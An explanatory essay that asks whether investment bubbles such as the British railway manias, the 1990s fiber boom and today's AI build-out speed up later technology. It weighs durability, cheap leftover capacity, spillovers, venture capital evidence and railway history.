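# Do infrastructure bubbles speed up the technology that follows? Railways, telecom fiber and AI

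## What is the claim, and what would have to be true?

Investors in British railways in the 1840s, and in American long-distance optical cable in the late 1990s, paid for more capacity than they could sell at a profit. Many of them lost heavily, but the track and cable remained. Some economists, investors and journalists conclude that such losses work as a subsidy, because later firms can use the infrastructure for far less than it cost to build, and new industries develop that rely on it. People now apply the same reasoning to AI, for which companies are buying chips, buildings and power supply on a very large scale. AI investment is still rising in late 2026, so a crash is hypothetical and most of the evidence has to come from older cases.

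The financial journalist Daniel Gross argues in favor of bubbles in *Pop!* (2007), but admits that the word has no satisfying textbook definition. Harford (2025) offers two workable definitions in *Are bubbles good, actually?*: either the prices of financial assets diverge from fundamental values, or people invest because they fear missing out or hope to sell to a greater fool. Both are hard to observe. A bubble can also be defined by its outcome, as a period in which asset prices or investment run far ahead of the earnings that later arrive. This definition is easier to check, but nobody can apply it with confidence until the earnings have arrived or failed to, so it is hard to use for AI now.

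Overinvestment is a narrower term that means building more capacity than customers will pay for at prices that recover its cost. A bubble in share prices can come and go without it. Amazon's shares fell from $113 to $6 when the internet bubble burst in 2000. Its customer numbers still rose every month, its founder Jeff Bezos recalled in a talk reported in PPC Land's *Bezos compares AI investment surge to internet bubble at Italian Tech Week* (2025). The fall in Amazon's share price left no idle equipment for others to buy cheaply. The subsidy argument depends on overinvestment in things that last.

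### Five links

For a crash to speed up later progress in this way, five things must hold:

1. A mania builds more than cautious investors would have built.
2. The assets outlast the crash.
3. Their services become cheap.
4. Price was what held new uses back.
5. The gain from the new uses exceeds the waste of the boom and the damage done by the crash.

Evidence of overbuilding is usually easy to find, but it can be weaker than it looks. In a magazine article on the dot-com crash, the venture capitalist William Janeway (2003) notes that the stock market financed three railway lines between New York and Chicago, enough to guarantee that none of them would make a profit. A second or third line over the same route adds less to what an economy can do than a first line to somewhere new. Miles of track therefore overstate how useful the leftover capacity is, where leftover capacity means the equipment,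 buildings and networks that still work after their first investors have lost their money.

To outlast the crash, an asset must be physically durable and somebody must find it worth keeping. Gross wrote in 2002, in a magazine of the NYU Stern business school, that some American telegraph lines of the 1840s and 1850s were taken down for scrap a few months after they went up. With AI, the worry is obsolescence. In Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson contrasts AI chips, which most of the largest cloud companies depreciate over five years, with the sites and power supply around them, which Microsoft's finance chief expects to last 15 to 20 years.

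Cheap infrastructure helps only if cost was the obstacle. In *The many paradoxes of broadband* (2003), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko doubted that the cost of long-distance fiber was holding broadband back. He estimated that a single strand could in principle carry all the traffic on the American internet backbone. The expensive part was the last stretch to each home, at roughly $1,500 per location. Most of that was labor and overhead, which a surplus of long-distance cable did nothing to lower. Households were also slow to subscribe. By 2001 well over 80% of them could get broadband, but only about a tenth of those had subscribed by the end of the year.

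Judging whether the gain exceeds the waste requires separating investors' losses from society's. When a share price collapses, or a bankrupt firm's network passes to a new owner for a tenth of its cost, wealth changes hands or turns out never to have existed. Society loses the labor and material that went into things nobody uses, along with whatever else the same money could have bought. Odlyzko put the cost of the new American long-haul networks at $70 billion to $100 billion. He estimated that $70 billion would have paid for fast connections for everyone in the country, if new fiber ran only as far as each neighborhood and existing wires covered the rest. The effects of the crash also count. *What history can teach us about AI frenzy* (Krugman, 2025) describes an earlier boom whose enthusiasts were right about the technology, but some of the companies still went bust and capital spending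 plunged.

The railways changed the world while their investors did badly, but this does not test the chain, because users can capture most of the value even when a railway is sensibly planned. In *Tracking the net effect of innovation*, Kay (1999) calculated that an original shareholder in the Great Western Railway, one of the best railway investments in Britain, would have earned about 5% a year by holding on until 1913. He explained that competition and regulation steadily eroded the company's margins, so most of the benefit went to the people who used the trains. This happened without a bankruptcy.

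### How a loss turns into a low price

Suppose a network costs $1 billion to build, never wears out, and costs $20 million a year to run. Its owners need a 10% annual return, or $100 million, so the network has to earn $120 million a year. Demand falls short, the owners go bankrupt, and a court sells the network for $100 million. The buyer also needs a 10% return, but that is now $10 million a year. With the same $20 million running cost, the network now has to earn only $30 million a year, a quarter of what it needed before. Accountants call the cut in the asset's recorded value a write-down.

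The size of the drop depends on how much of the total was building cost, so leftover capacity helps most when it was expensive to build and is cheap to run. If the network had cost $200 million a year to run, the same bankruptcy would have lowered the revenue it needed from $300 million to $210 million, a fall of 30% instead of 75%.

However, $30 million is the minimum the buyer needs, and it may well charge more. An owner without rivals would keep charging whatever customers would bear and keep the savings from the low purchase price as profit. Bidders who expected that would have pushed the sale price up toward $1 billion. A network sells for a tenth of its cost largely because the price of its service has already fallen, or because bidders expect it to fall.

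Excess capacity in the hands of competitors pushes the price down, and this can happen without any bankruptcy. The $1 billion is a sunk cost, meaning that no later decision can recover it, so the owner's only choice each year is whether to keep the network running. Suppose the network brings in $50 million a year and costs $20 million to run. The remaining $30 million is a poor 3% return on the original outlay, but shutting down would bring in nothing, so the owner keeps it running. If there are two such networks and each can carry all the traffic, each owner gains by undercutting the other at any price above running cost, and the price falls toward that cost. Odlyzko applied the same logic to American phone and cable companies that might face wireless rivals. They could keep many of their customers by writing down their assets and accepting lower revenue, which would be disastrous for their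 shareholders and bondholders. In a case like this, bankruptcy comes after the low prices and mainly clears the debts so that somebody can keep the network running.

Prices this low will not cover the cost of building a second network. They last until demand fills the spare capacity or the equipment wears out. Mergers can end them sooner, as they did in two of the cases in *Pop!*. Western Union owned most of the telegraph lines within a decade of the telegraph boom, and seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the American rail system by the early twentieth century.

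### Faster than what?

Someone who says that a bubble speeds up progress may be comparing it with a world where cautious investors built less from the start (the no-boom baseline) or with one where the boom went on without a crash (the continued-boom baseline).

Whether a bubble helped can depend on the baseline. Suppose cautious investors would add 10 units of capacity a year. A boom adds 25 a year for four years and then collapses, and nobody builds anything for the next three years. Seven years after the start, there are 100 units. The cautious investors would have built 70, so the bubble helped compared with no boom. A boom that kept its pace would have built 175, so the crash did harm compared with a continued boom. If building stayed at zero for six years instead of three, the cautious investors would catch up in year ten, and their equipment would be newer.

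The right baseline depends on the question. To judge whether a past bubble was regrettable, we need to compare it with no boom, but to judge whether a crash would speed up AI, we need to compare it with continued investment. Even if a bubble led to faster progress than no boom would have, that is no reason to welcome the crash, because the overbuilding created the capacity and the crash only changed who owned it and perhaps what it cost to use.

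Writers on the subject mostly seem to compare a boom with what would have happened without it, though few say so explicitly. Gross concedes that Sears, Western Union, Google and others "may all have developed anyway" and claims only that they would have developed differently, which is a much weaker claim than that they came sooner. Marginal Revolution's review of *Pop!* (2007) praises the book but objects to its treatment of the 1920s, arguing that a smoother economic path would have brought the better parts of the New Deal with fewer overreactions. The historian William Quinn, whom Harford consulted, instead compares Britain's railway bubble with the central planning through which much of Europe got its railways. By that standard, Quinn says, the bubble left Britain with a very inefficient network, which still causes trouble.

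### Where the argument came from

The observation behind the claim is two centuries old. Odlyzko quotes an anonymous American work of 1825 whose author found that British canals had ruined their owners but probably benefited the public. The author meant this as a warning about the canal mania then beginning in the United States, and called it absurd to assume that canals would do good everywhere because they had done good in the right places.

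After the internet crash of 2000, people revived the idea as consolation. In a March 2002 article titled "Is the Information Revolution Dead?", the economist W. Brian Arthur compared the internet with the British railway mania of the 1840s, whose crash gave way to a much larger phase of railway growth. Techdirt's *Dot Com Boom Is Just Beginning* (2002) described the sequence as a bubble, then a bust, then a period when people made real money. Arthur predicted that the next phase would "be a giant", which is a forecast of more building. The passages that The Cyber Scene (2002) quotes from him don't mention a subsidy from cheap leftover infrastructure.

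The subsidy version took shape over the next year or so. Gross's 2002 article for NYU Stern argued that the bankrupt fiber companies, like the early telegraph companies, may have failed as investments but left a highly useful network behind. The economist Bradford DeLong took up the idea in his 2003 essay "Profits of Doom". That September Odlyzko, who was not an enthusiast, described the surplus fiber as a "(wasteful) gift" to the nation. A month later Janeway wrote that when a bubble bursts "the fibre is in the ground", and recommended the work of Carlota Perez, an economist who treats such crashes as a regular part of every technological revolution.

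Gross generalized this argument in *Pop!*, arguing that infrastructure outlasts its owners and that entrepreneurs with lower costs reuse it. He also counted benefits that have little to do with cheap capacity. Google, for instance, hired engineers who had lost their jobs in the bust and sold advertising to people the boom had brought online. In his 1920s case, the lasting benefit was the New Deal's financial regulation, which was a response to the crash rather than something the boom had built. Marketplace (2007) liked the book but said its thesis was not really new, because it had once been a major tradition in economics.

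Bezos applied the argument to AI at a conference in Turin on October 3, 2025. He called the AI boom an industrial bubble, as opposed to a financial one like the 2008 banking crisis, which he thought simply bad. *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI's Sam Altman* (Paoli, 2025) quotes him as saying that societies benefit from "those investors". *AI in an 'industrial bubble' but will benefit society, says Bezos* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) and the longer quotations in PPC Land have "inventions" instead, which fits his first example better. In that example, the biotech boom of the 1990s, investors lost their money and the public got a couple of life-saving drugs. His other example was fiber, whose builders went bankrupt while everyone else got to use the cable. Only the fiber example depends on the five links, because knowledge of how to make a drug does not wear out and can outlast a boom even if all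 the equipment is scrapped.

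## Why would a bubble build what careful investors would not?

Careful investors reject projects they expect to lose money. This usually benefits society, because a project that customers will not pay for probably wastes labor and materials. Anyone who defends bubbles therefore has to explain why expected profit is a poor guide to what is worth building.

### Innovators keep little of what they create

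One possible reason is spillovers, the benefits that go to people other than the investor who paid for them. *It's tough turning ideas into gold* (Harford, 2015) gives the example of glass. Venice forbade its glassmakers to leave, on pain of death, but some left anyway, the technique spread, and glass is now cheap enough to throw away.

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that US companies kept about 3.7% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. He used data on the whole economy rather than on individual inventions, with productivity growth as a measure of how much innovation lowered production costs. Profits would rise after a spell of fast productivity growth if innovators kept most of that saving, but would barely move if rivals copied them quickly and prices fell almost as fast as costs. Nordhaus combined the size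 of the profit response with an assumption about how fast imitation reduces that profit.

Imitation can greatly reduce the share of an invention's value that its owner keeps. Suppose an invention saves $100 million a year for 30 years. Its owner keeps 10% of the saving in the first year, and imitators then reduce the owner's income by a fifth each year. Ignoring interest, the owner earns about $50 million of the $3 billion saved, or 1.7%.

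If investors expect to keep only a small share of the value they create, they will refuse many projects that would benefit everyone else. A mania could make up for this by leading investors to overestimate their share. Take a project that costs $100 million and would create $1 billion of value. An investor who expects to keep 3.7% would get back $37 million and refuses. An investor who wrongly expects to keep 15% pays for the project, gets back the same $37 million and loses $63 million, while other people gain $963 million. But investors in a mania may also overestimate the value itself. If they spend $100 million on something they expect to create $1 billion of value and it creates only $50 million, society loses as well.

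The dot-com boom probably had some of each. Harford reports Nordhaus's calculation that the share prices of internet-era companies made sense only if those companies could keep about 90% of the value they created. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of Nordhaus's paper, suggests that investors may have helped cause the bubble by overestimating this share, which is the useful mistake. But 3.7% is an average over half a century of innovation, and it may not apply to the extra projects in a mania, some of which are hardly innovations, such as another cable along a route that already has several.

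Spillovers are also the standard argument for public funding. If most of the benefit of research goes to the public, the government can pay for it without anyone being fooled or going bankrupt. Officials can also direct the money to work with large spillovers, whereas speculators buy whatever they expect to rise in price. Defenders of bubbles can reply that officials choose badly too, and that voters may refuse to pay. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on a judgment about politics, and it justifies a bubble only as a second-best substitute for public funding.

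In *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012), William Janeway argues that governments pay for basic research that no investor would fund, often for the sake of defense or health. Speculators then pay for the long period of trial and error in which people find out what the technology is good for. Janeway considers a bubble productive if people are speculating on something that can raise productivity, such as railways or electrification, and if the speculation stays mainly in the stock market. When speculation spreads to banks, the crash can cut off credit to businesses that had no part in the boom.

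Quinn criticized Britain's railway bubble for leaving an inefficient network. But he also told Harford that a bursting bubble has limited effects when banks have stayed out of it, as he thinks they did in the 1840s. The internet boom fits Janeway's test less clearly. According to Stratechery, shareholders bore most of the losses on dot-com companies, but the telecom companies that laid the fiber had serious debt problems.

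If Janeway is right, the public money that came before the bubbles deserves some of the credit people give them. For about forty years, American venture capital, which buys stakes in young companies, has gone mainly into information technology and biotechnology. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) treats government policy as a possible explanation for that concentration.

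### Networks that pay only when they are nearly finished

Carlota Perez argues that infrastructure such as a canal system, a railway or a data network must reach many places before most people have a use for it, so the early parts earn little. For example, ten towns have 45 possible connections between them, but a network that reaches five of the towns provides only 10, or 22%. An investor who wants dividends will not pay for the early stretches. In a bubble, investors buy shares because they expect to resell them at a higher price, so companies can keep building through the years without profits.

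Counting connections overstates this argument, because it treats every pair of towns as equally important. Builders usually start with the busiest route, which can be profitable on its own, and later routes are often worse. A company or government able to build the whole network would also collect the gains from finishing it, so it would not need a mania. The argument is weaker for assets that are useful alone, such as a single data center.

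The network argument belongs to a much larger theory. Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, places her work in the tradition of the economist Joseph Schumpeter and looks for regularities in how innovation unfolds. In her best-known book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she identifies five technological revolutions since the 1770s. They began with mechanized cotton and canals, and continued with steam and railways, then steel and electricity, then oil and the car, and most recently computing. Each lasts roughly half a century and goes through the same sequence:

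1. **Installation.** Investors move money from mature industries into the new technology. For two or three decades they finance new firms and the infrastructure those firms need. Toward the end, share prices lose contact with what the firms earn, and fortunes pile up at the top.
2. **Crash.** The bubble bursts and many of the builders fail. The infrastructure remains.
3. **Institutional reform.** Governments change the rules for finance, taxes, work and welfare. This can take a few years or more than a decade.
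4. **Deployment.** Companies that make and sell things take over from financiers in deciding where investment goes. The technology spreads through the whole economy for another two or three decades, which Perez calls a golden age.

Reform is essential because the crash leaves the economy with new equipment but rules that predate it. Much of the income during installation has gone to a small group, so too few customers may have money to spend, however cheap the capacity has become. Investors may also find it more profitable to trade existing assets than to finance production. Perez's usual example is mass production. American factories could make cars and appliances in huge numbers by 1929, but in her account the golden age came only after the financial regulation of the 1930s, the growth of the welfare state and the spread of cheap mortgages after the Second World War. In a 2013 interview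 quoted on her website, Perez called for a radical change in taxes to make investing in the real economy more profitable than staying in the "casino".

Perez's theory offers weaker support for the idea that a crash works as a subsidy than people often suggest when they cite her. In her account, cheap leftover capacity is not enough, and the crash matters largely because it weakens the financiers and makes reform politically possible. A country that could pass the same reforms without a crash would have the most important part of the sequence anyway.

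Carlota Perez's dates are also loose enough to fit almost any history. In a March 2002 article excerpted on her website, W. Brian Arthur concluded from her theory that the golden age "has yet to come". Perez later treated the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as two halves of one turning point. In August 2025 the journalist John Thornhill covered her work under the headline "Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI", so the golden age was still in the future 23 years after Arthur's article. Perez can rightly answer that reform depends on politics and so has no fixed schedule, but then nobody can use her theory to predict when a golden age will begin. The theory also rests on only five revolutions, and the fifth is unfinished.

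### Shared optimism

In their book *Boom* (2024), Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber focus more on how a bubble changes people's plans than on the physical infrastructure it leaves behind. They call the useful kind an inflection bubble, in which investors bet that the future will be very different from the past. They contrast it with the more damaging mean-reversion bubble, such as the one in American subprime mortgages in the 2000s.

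Their main argument is that investments depend on each other. In an example that Stratechery quotes, internet service providers and search engines made online shops a better idea, and the shops encouraged businesses that earned money from advertising. Those businesses paid for free content, which gave people more reason to buy an internet connection.

Suppose an online shop and an internet provider each cost $10 million to set up. Each brings in $15 million if the other exists and nothing if it doesn't. An investor who sees a 50% chance that the other business will appear expects only $7.5 million in revenue and refuses. If both investors think this way, neither business gets started, although both would have made money if they had been built together. If general enthusiasm raises each investor's estimate to 80%, each expects $12 million and goes ahead. Because both businesses then exist,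 each makes a $5 million profit.

Nobody loses money in this example, so it isn't a bubble by the outcome-based definition. Coordination needs shared optimism, which a credible public plan or a firm large enough to build both halves could also supply. The losses in a bubble come from optimism beyond what coordination requires.

Hobart and Huber also argue that a boom pays for many experiments at once, so discoveries that would have come one after another come at the same time. Ben Thompson of Stratechery gives an example from the browser war of the 1990s. In 1999 Microsoft, hurrying to beat its rival Netscape, introduced a feature that let a web page fetch new data without reloading. Thompson credits it with turning the browser into a tool for work, which in the long run undermined Microsoft's own Windows business. High computer prices during the boom led to another advance. Most internet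 startups ran on expensive servers from Sun Microsystems, but Google avoided the expense by building everything on ordinary cheap hardware and free software. This advance therefore did not depend on equipment becoming cheap after the crash.

This is persuasive as a description, but it is barely tested. Thompson told Hobart that *Boom* had few charts and little microeconomics and read like an exhortation, and Hobart agreed that it was one. Thompson offers a comparison with virtual reality, which never had a bubble. Meta's virtual reality division has had $10.8 billion in revenue since late 2020 against costs of $83.2 billion, and he wonders whether many startups would have got further. He concedes, though, that the companies would blame the technology, which may not be ready.

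Investors can also overbuild without being especially optimistic. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) describes the AI boom as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. A large technology company that spends too much loses money, while one that falls behind could lose its whole business, so each spends heavily whatever the others do. Goswami still calls this a productive bubble. However, when companies spend to protect their share of the same customers, some of what they build will duplicate what their rivals are building, and the spillover argument does not justify the duplicates.

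### How a bubble can raise growth in theory

Economists have built formal models in which speculation offsets the underinvestment that spillovers cause. An early one is Jacques Olivier's "Growth-Enhancing Bubbles" (2000), in which growth comes from new firms, each with a new product. Founding a firm takes research, and every new product adds to the knowledge that later founders use for free. People keep founding firms until the cost of creating another equals what the stock market will pay for it. They stop too early because nobody pays them for the knowledge they pass on.

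Olivier then allows shares to trade above the value of firms' future profits. Suppose a firm costs $10 million to create and its future profits are worth $8 million today. Nobody would found it without a bubble, but founding it becomes profitable if savers will pay $11 million for the shares because they expect to resell them to the next generation. The $3 million above the value of the profits has to grow at the rate of interest, or savers would do better elsewhere, and it can keep growing only if the economy grows fast enough for later savers to afford the shares. The additional firms add to the stock of knowledge, which makes research cheaper and speeds up growth.

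A bubble's effect on growth depends on what people speculate on. If they bid up land or gold, the bubble takes savings that could have funded new firms, and growth falls. The effect also depends on the high prices reaching people deciding whether to start something new.

In this model, the bubble raises growth only while it lasts, because a crash would take away the founders' incentive. The model therefore gives a reason to prefer some bubbles to no boom, but no reason to prefer a crash to a continued boom.

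### What venture capitalists fund in hot markets

The best direct evidence on whether booms fund different ideas comes from venture capital. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American startups that received their first funding between 1985 and 2004, and recorded their outcomes as of the end of 2010. They divided the 80 quarters into active and quiet halves by the number of startups funded. They did this separately within three periods so that the industry's long-term growth would not distort the split.

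| | Active quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Startups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in first three years (companies that went public) | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Companies funded in hot markets failed more often, but those that went public were worth more. This is what one would expect if investors were making riskier bets. Carelessness alone would have raised the failure rate without making the successes any better. The differences survived controls for industry, location and the amount of money raised. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf left out 1998–2000, the link between hot markets and failure shrank by more than half but did not disappear, and the link with a higher value on going public hardly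 changed.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested whether risky technologies just happened to arrive in years when money was plentiful by looking at fundraising by buyout funds, which buy established companies with steady revenue. Pension funds and university endowments often decide how much to put into buyout funds and venture funds at the same time. When buyout funds raise a lot, venture capitalists therefore tend to get more money too, for reasons that have little to do with new technology. They used buyout fundraising from five to eight quarters earlier to isolate this part of venture funding, and the pattern was stronger than before. This is much better evidence than a simple correlation, but the test would fail if general optimism drove both buyout fundraising and the appetite for unusual startups up to two years later.

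The same venture firms also made riskier investments in hot markets than in quiet ones. This was clearest among the most experienced firms. Less experienced investors had more failures in hot markets without clearly bigger successes to make up for them.

These averages imply that the active quarters produced roughly 0.65 patents per startup funded and the quiet quarters roughly 0.70, counting only companies that eventually went public. The extra money therefore produced more patents mainly because it funded more than twice as many startups. Patents from the active quarters each received about 50% more citations, which suggests that the ideas were more influential.

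Plentiful money can make investors bolder because startups usually raise money in stages, and the first investors depend on others to fund the later stages. Suppose it costs $2 million to find out whether an idea works, with a 10% chance of success, and another $20 million to turn a working idea into a business worth $200 million. If the first investor is confident that more money will be available when needed, the expected cost is $4 million and the expected value is $20 million. If later funding is uncertain, the startup needs the full $22 million at the start, and much of it may be spent before anyone admits that the idea has failed, so the same idea becomes a bad investment. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call this problem financing risk, and argue in a theoretical paper that extremely novel technologies may need hot markets to get through their early years.

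By the same reasoning, a crash is bad for novel ideas, and the studies that Janeway and colleagues review support this. Venture-backed startups account for an unusually large share of the most-cited American patents, and that share rises in booms and falls in downturns. After the dot-com crash, venture firms with heavy losses in information technology became more likely to stop funding their biotechnology companies too, although nothing had gone wrong with biotechnology.

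More money doesn't always fund more experiments, either. A study of 1987–1995 in the same review found that when commitments to venture funds doubled, the prices investors paid for startups rose by 7% to 20%. Since 2014, very large late-stage investments have coincided with a fall in the number of startups that get early funding. One explanation is that when a few investors control most of the late-stage money, early investors concentrate on the startups those few are likely to fund. A boom of this kind would fund a narrower range of experiments.

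### What patents are worth in a bubble

*Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) studies established listed companies, using more than a million patents. It counts an industry as being in a bubble if its shares had at least doubled in two years, beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points over the same period, and gained more than 50% over five years. This gives 74 cases between 1962 and 2017, each covering one industry in one year. The rule doesn't require a crash, so it probably includes some booms that were justified.

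Bubbles came with about 15% more patents in a given field of technology. Haddad and colleagues estimated what investors thought a patent was worth from the change in the owner's share price in the three days after the patent was issued. During bubbles this value was about 30% higher per patent, and 40% to 50% higher for each company's yearly total. The companies' profits, sales and productivity over the next five years were no better than usual. Investors overpaid, but for a given number of citations the patents brought in about as much profit as in ordinary times, so there is no sign here that the extra inventions were of poor quality.

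When a company innovates, its rivals normally lose sales and their share prices fall. Haddad and colleagues found that during bubbles the rivals still lost sales, but their share prices hardly reacted. They explain this with a model in which investors agree about the industry as a whole but disagree about which companies will win. Each company's shares end up with the people who believe in it most, and they don't see a rival's invention as a threat. High share prices then encourage people to start more companies than the market has room for. A successful newcomer pushes out a weaker company, so it adds only the difference between the two, but its owners count all its profit as a gain.

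If part of an innovator's profit is taken from rivals, investors may want too much innovation even without a mania, and a bubble makes the excess worse. This weakens the spillover argument, but how much depends on the size of rivals' losses relative to everyone else's gains. In the same data, a given percentage increase in research by companies working on similar technology raised a firm's sales roughly four to eight times as much as the same increase in competitors' research lowered them. That favors the spillover argument on average, although Haddad and colleagues did not test whether the benefits to other companies hold up during bubbles.

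Their results are also hard to reconcile with models like Olivier's. They argue that if a bubble were just an extra amount on top of the share price, it would not make the price respond more strongly to news of the company's own patents or less strongly to news of a rival's.

### Bubbles that people forget

The best-known arguments for bubbles rely on a short list of technologies that turned out to matter, such as railways, electricity and the internet. A list made without knowing how each bubble ended would look different. Janeway and colleagues mention venture capital booms in electronics in the 1960s and personal computers in the 1980s, but also in clean energy in 2004–2006 and cryptocurrencies in 2016–2018. Goswami cites an estimate that, at the height of the crypto boom, speculative trading was more than a thousand times as large as the underlying economic activity. The Richmond Fed's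 summary of the patent study describes a much older boom whose expeditions found only a few cannons.

Hobart and Huber can say that these were not inflection bubbles, but investors in crypto also believed that the future would be very different from the past. If a bubble counts as good only after its technology has succeeded, the claim that good bubbles lead to progress is true by definition and doesn't help someone living through a bubble.

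Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch studied 58 technologies over 150 years, and only some of them set off speculation. Janeway and colleagues report that the ones that did tended to combine uncertainty about how the technology would make money with amateur investors and a story that aligned people's beliefs. Goldfarb and Kirsch were studying what causes bubbles. To test whether bubbles speed up progress, researchers would have to compare how fast similar technologies developed with and without a bubble in a sample like theirs.

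Careful investors might also have built much of the same thing. In a study of 46 new products, including cars, lasers and penicillin, crowds of companies rushed in and most later disappeared. This happened well before a formal venture capital industry existed, and economists can explain it without assuming that investors were speculating. Nobody knows at first which version of a product customers will want, so many companies try, and most close once the answer is clear. The economists Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi have shown that share prices can soar and then collapse even when every investor is rational. Prices rise as people learn that a technology works. They fall when the technology becomes so widespread that its risks affect the whole economy and investors can no longer avoid them by holding other shares.

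## What did the railway manias leave behind?

British investors rushed into railways three times between the mid-1830s and the mid-1860s, with very different results. The sums in this table come from Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania of the 1860s*. The last sum was close to a fifth of Britain's annual national income.

| Mania | Money invested | Result for shareholders | Addition to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
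| 1830s | About £80 million | Better returns than the market, for those who held on | Main lines between the largest cities |
| 1840s | About £160 million | Average dividend of 1.8% in 1850 | Over 4,500 miles, creating a national network |
| 1860s | About £170 million | Heavy losses in 1866 and 1867 | About 5,000 miles, inefficiently laid out |

Railway share prices crashed in 1837, but a few years later many of the lines begun during the 1830s mania were doing well. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, gives much of the credit to the revenue forecasts. Specialists called traffic takers estimated a line's revenue from the traffic already using the roads and canals along its route, and in the 1830s their estimates were very good. This mania wasn't a bubble by the outcome-based definition, because the expected earnings arrived. It also isn't evidence that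 investors' losses subsidize progress, since investors who held their shares didn't lose money.

### The mania of the 1840s

The success of the 1830s encouraged a much larger mania. Companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the miles of railway it authorized each year are a good measure of the excitement. Parliament authorized 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, then 1,354 in 1847 and only 8 in 1850.

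Spending peaked later than enthusiasm because construction usually began about a year after approval and then took several years. In 1847 companies invested about £44 million, when the whole national budget was about £50 million. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) cites an estimate that railway construction came to 6.7% of GDP that year. Share prices had already begun to fall in autumn 1845, and by April 1850 they were 66% below their peak. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares that were originally priced at £50, once reached £120 and were down to £20 in late 1849.

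Investors had badly overestimated demand. Railway revenue was about £6 million in 1845, and Odlyzko calculates that shareholders were in effect counting on it to reach £60 million by the early 1850s, but it was only £15 million in 1852. They had hoped for dividends of 10%, but *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) reports an average of 1.83% on ordinary shares in 1850, a little over half of what government bonds paid.

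### Building through the crash

Railway companies invested more in 1850, when their share prices were near their lowest, than in any year before 1845. Few shareholders wanted this, but so much money had gone into half-built lines that finishing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them and getting nothing.

Suppose a line costs £1 million to build, and the company has spent £600,000 when it becomes clear that the line will earn only £20,000 a year after running costs. Nobody would have started the project for a 2% return. But the £600,000 is a sunk cost, and spending the remaining £400,000 to earn £20,000 a year gives a 5% return, so the company goes ahead.

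This logic doesn't apply to a line on which the company has spent almost nothing. By the end of 1852 Parliament had authorized about 11,500 miles in Britain, including the older lines, but only 6,805 were open in 1853. Much of the mileage promised during the mania was therefore still unbuilt several years after the crash.

The lines that did open soon attracted traffic. In 1849 *The Times* predicted that railway traffic would nearly double by 1875, and a leading financial analyst called such estimates visionary. Revenue had doubled by 1857. Freight grew faster than people had expected, and passengers' share of revenue fell from 68% in 1844 to 47% in 1853.

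Competition probably did more than the crash to make the railways cheap to use. Hardly any British railway went bankrupt before 1866, so the crash did not let new owners buy the lines for a fraction of their cost and charge less. The original companies carried on and paid low dividends. Campbell and Turner measured competition by reconstructing the network from timetables, removing one stretch of line at a time, and checking whether passengers could still complete their journeys by another route. In 1843, 67% of stretches had no substitute, but by 1850 only 29% had none. There is also plenty of evidence that companies cut fares to win traffic from rivals with shorter or faster routes.

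The same competition helps explain the overbuilding. Campbell and Turner argue that established companies faced a prisoner's dilemma like the one Goswami sees in AI, because a company that didn't build while its rivals did could have lost its traffic. Companies therefore built the duplicate lines that gave passengers a choice partly to defend their traffic.

### The third mania

The losses of the 1840s put investors off ordinary railway shares for many years. But towns still wanted railways, and by the 1860s promoters had found less obvious ways to raise money. They relied increasingly on bonds and on preference shares, which pay dividends before ordinary shares do. Investors considered both safe because Parliament had long limited how much of a railway's capital could come from borrowing. But promoters, lawyers and construction contractors worked around those limits and hid the growing risk.

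Many promoters never meant to run a railway. They got permission for a line joining a town served by one large company to a town served by another, then invited both companies to bid for it. The buyer could use the new line to take some of its rival's traffic, so each company had a reason to buy even if the line was worth little on its own.

The London finance house Overend, Gurney collapsed in May 1866, and railway shares crashed again in 1867. Britain's network grew from about 10,400 miles in 1860 to 15,500 in 1870. That growth was half of the mileage Britain added between 1860 and the network's peak around 1914, and Odlyzko attributes most of it to a few years of financing. But he told Harford it was debatable whether the gain to society exceeded the investors' losses.

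In June 1866 a letter writer in *The Times* argued that even overpriced railways that ruined their investors left the nation better off, and that if the law stopped such schemes, investors would probably put the money into something less useful. People make almost exactly the same subsidy argument today.

### What railways were worth

Economic historians often measure the benefit of railways by their social saving, the extra cost of moving the same people and goods by the next best transport. This overstates the gain, because some people would have stayed at home if travel had cost more. Suppose a trip would have cost three times as much without railways, and people would have made only a third as many trips. The true gain is then about 55% of the social saving (the natural logarithm of 3, divided by 2).

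The answer also depends heavily on what people would have used instead of railways. The historian Gary Hawke estimated the saving to passengers in England and Wales in 1865. His method gives about 1.6% of GDP if first-class rail travel was like a seat inside a stagecoach, but 5.8% if it was like hiring a private carriage. Leunig (2005), in the working paper *Time is money*, cut Hawke's estimated savings by two-thirds, partly because most third-class passengers would have walked rather than paid for a coach.

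Walking is cheap but slow, so the published version, Leunig's *Time is Money* (2006), adds the value of the time saved. It values working time at the employer's hourly labor cost and leisure time at half the take-home wage. The total saving reached 14% of national income in 1912, 10 percentage points from time and 4 from fares. Allowing for trips people would not have made without railways reduces the gain to 6%. On these figures, passenger railways accounted for about a sixth of Britain's productivity growth between 1843 and 1912.

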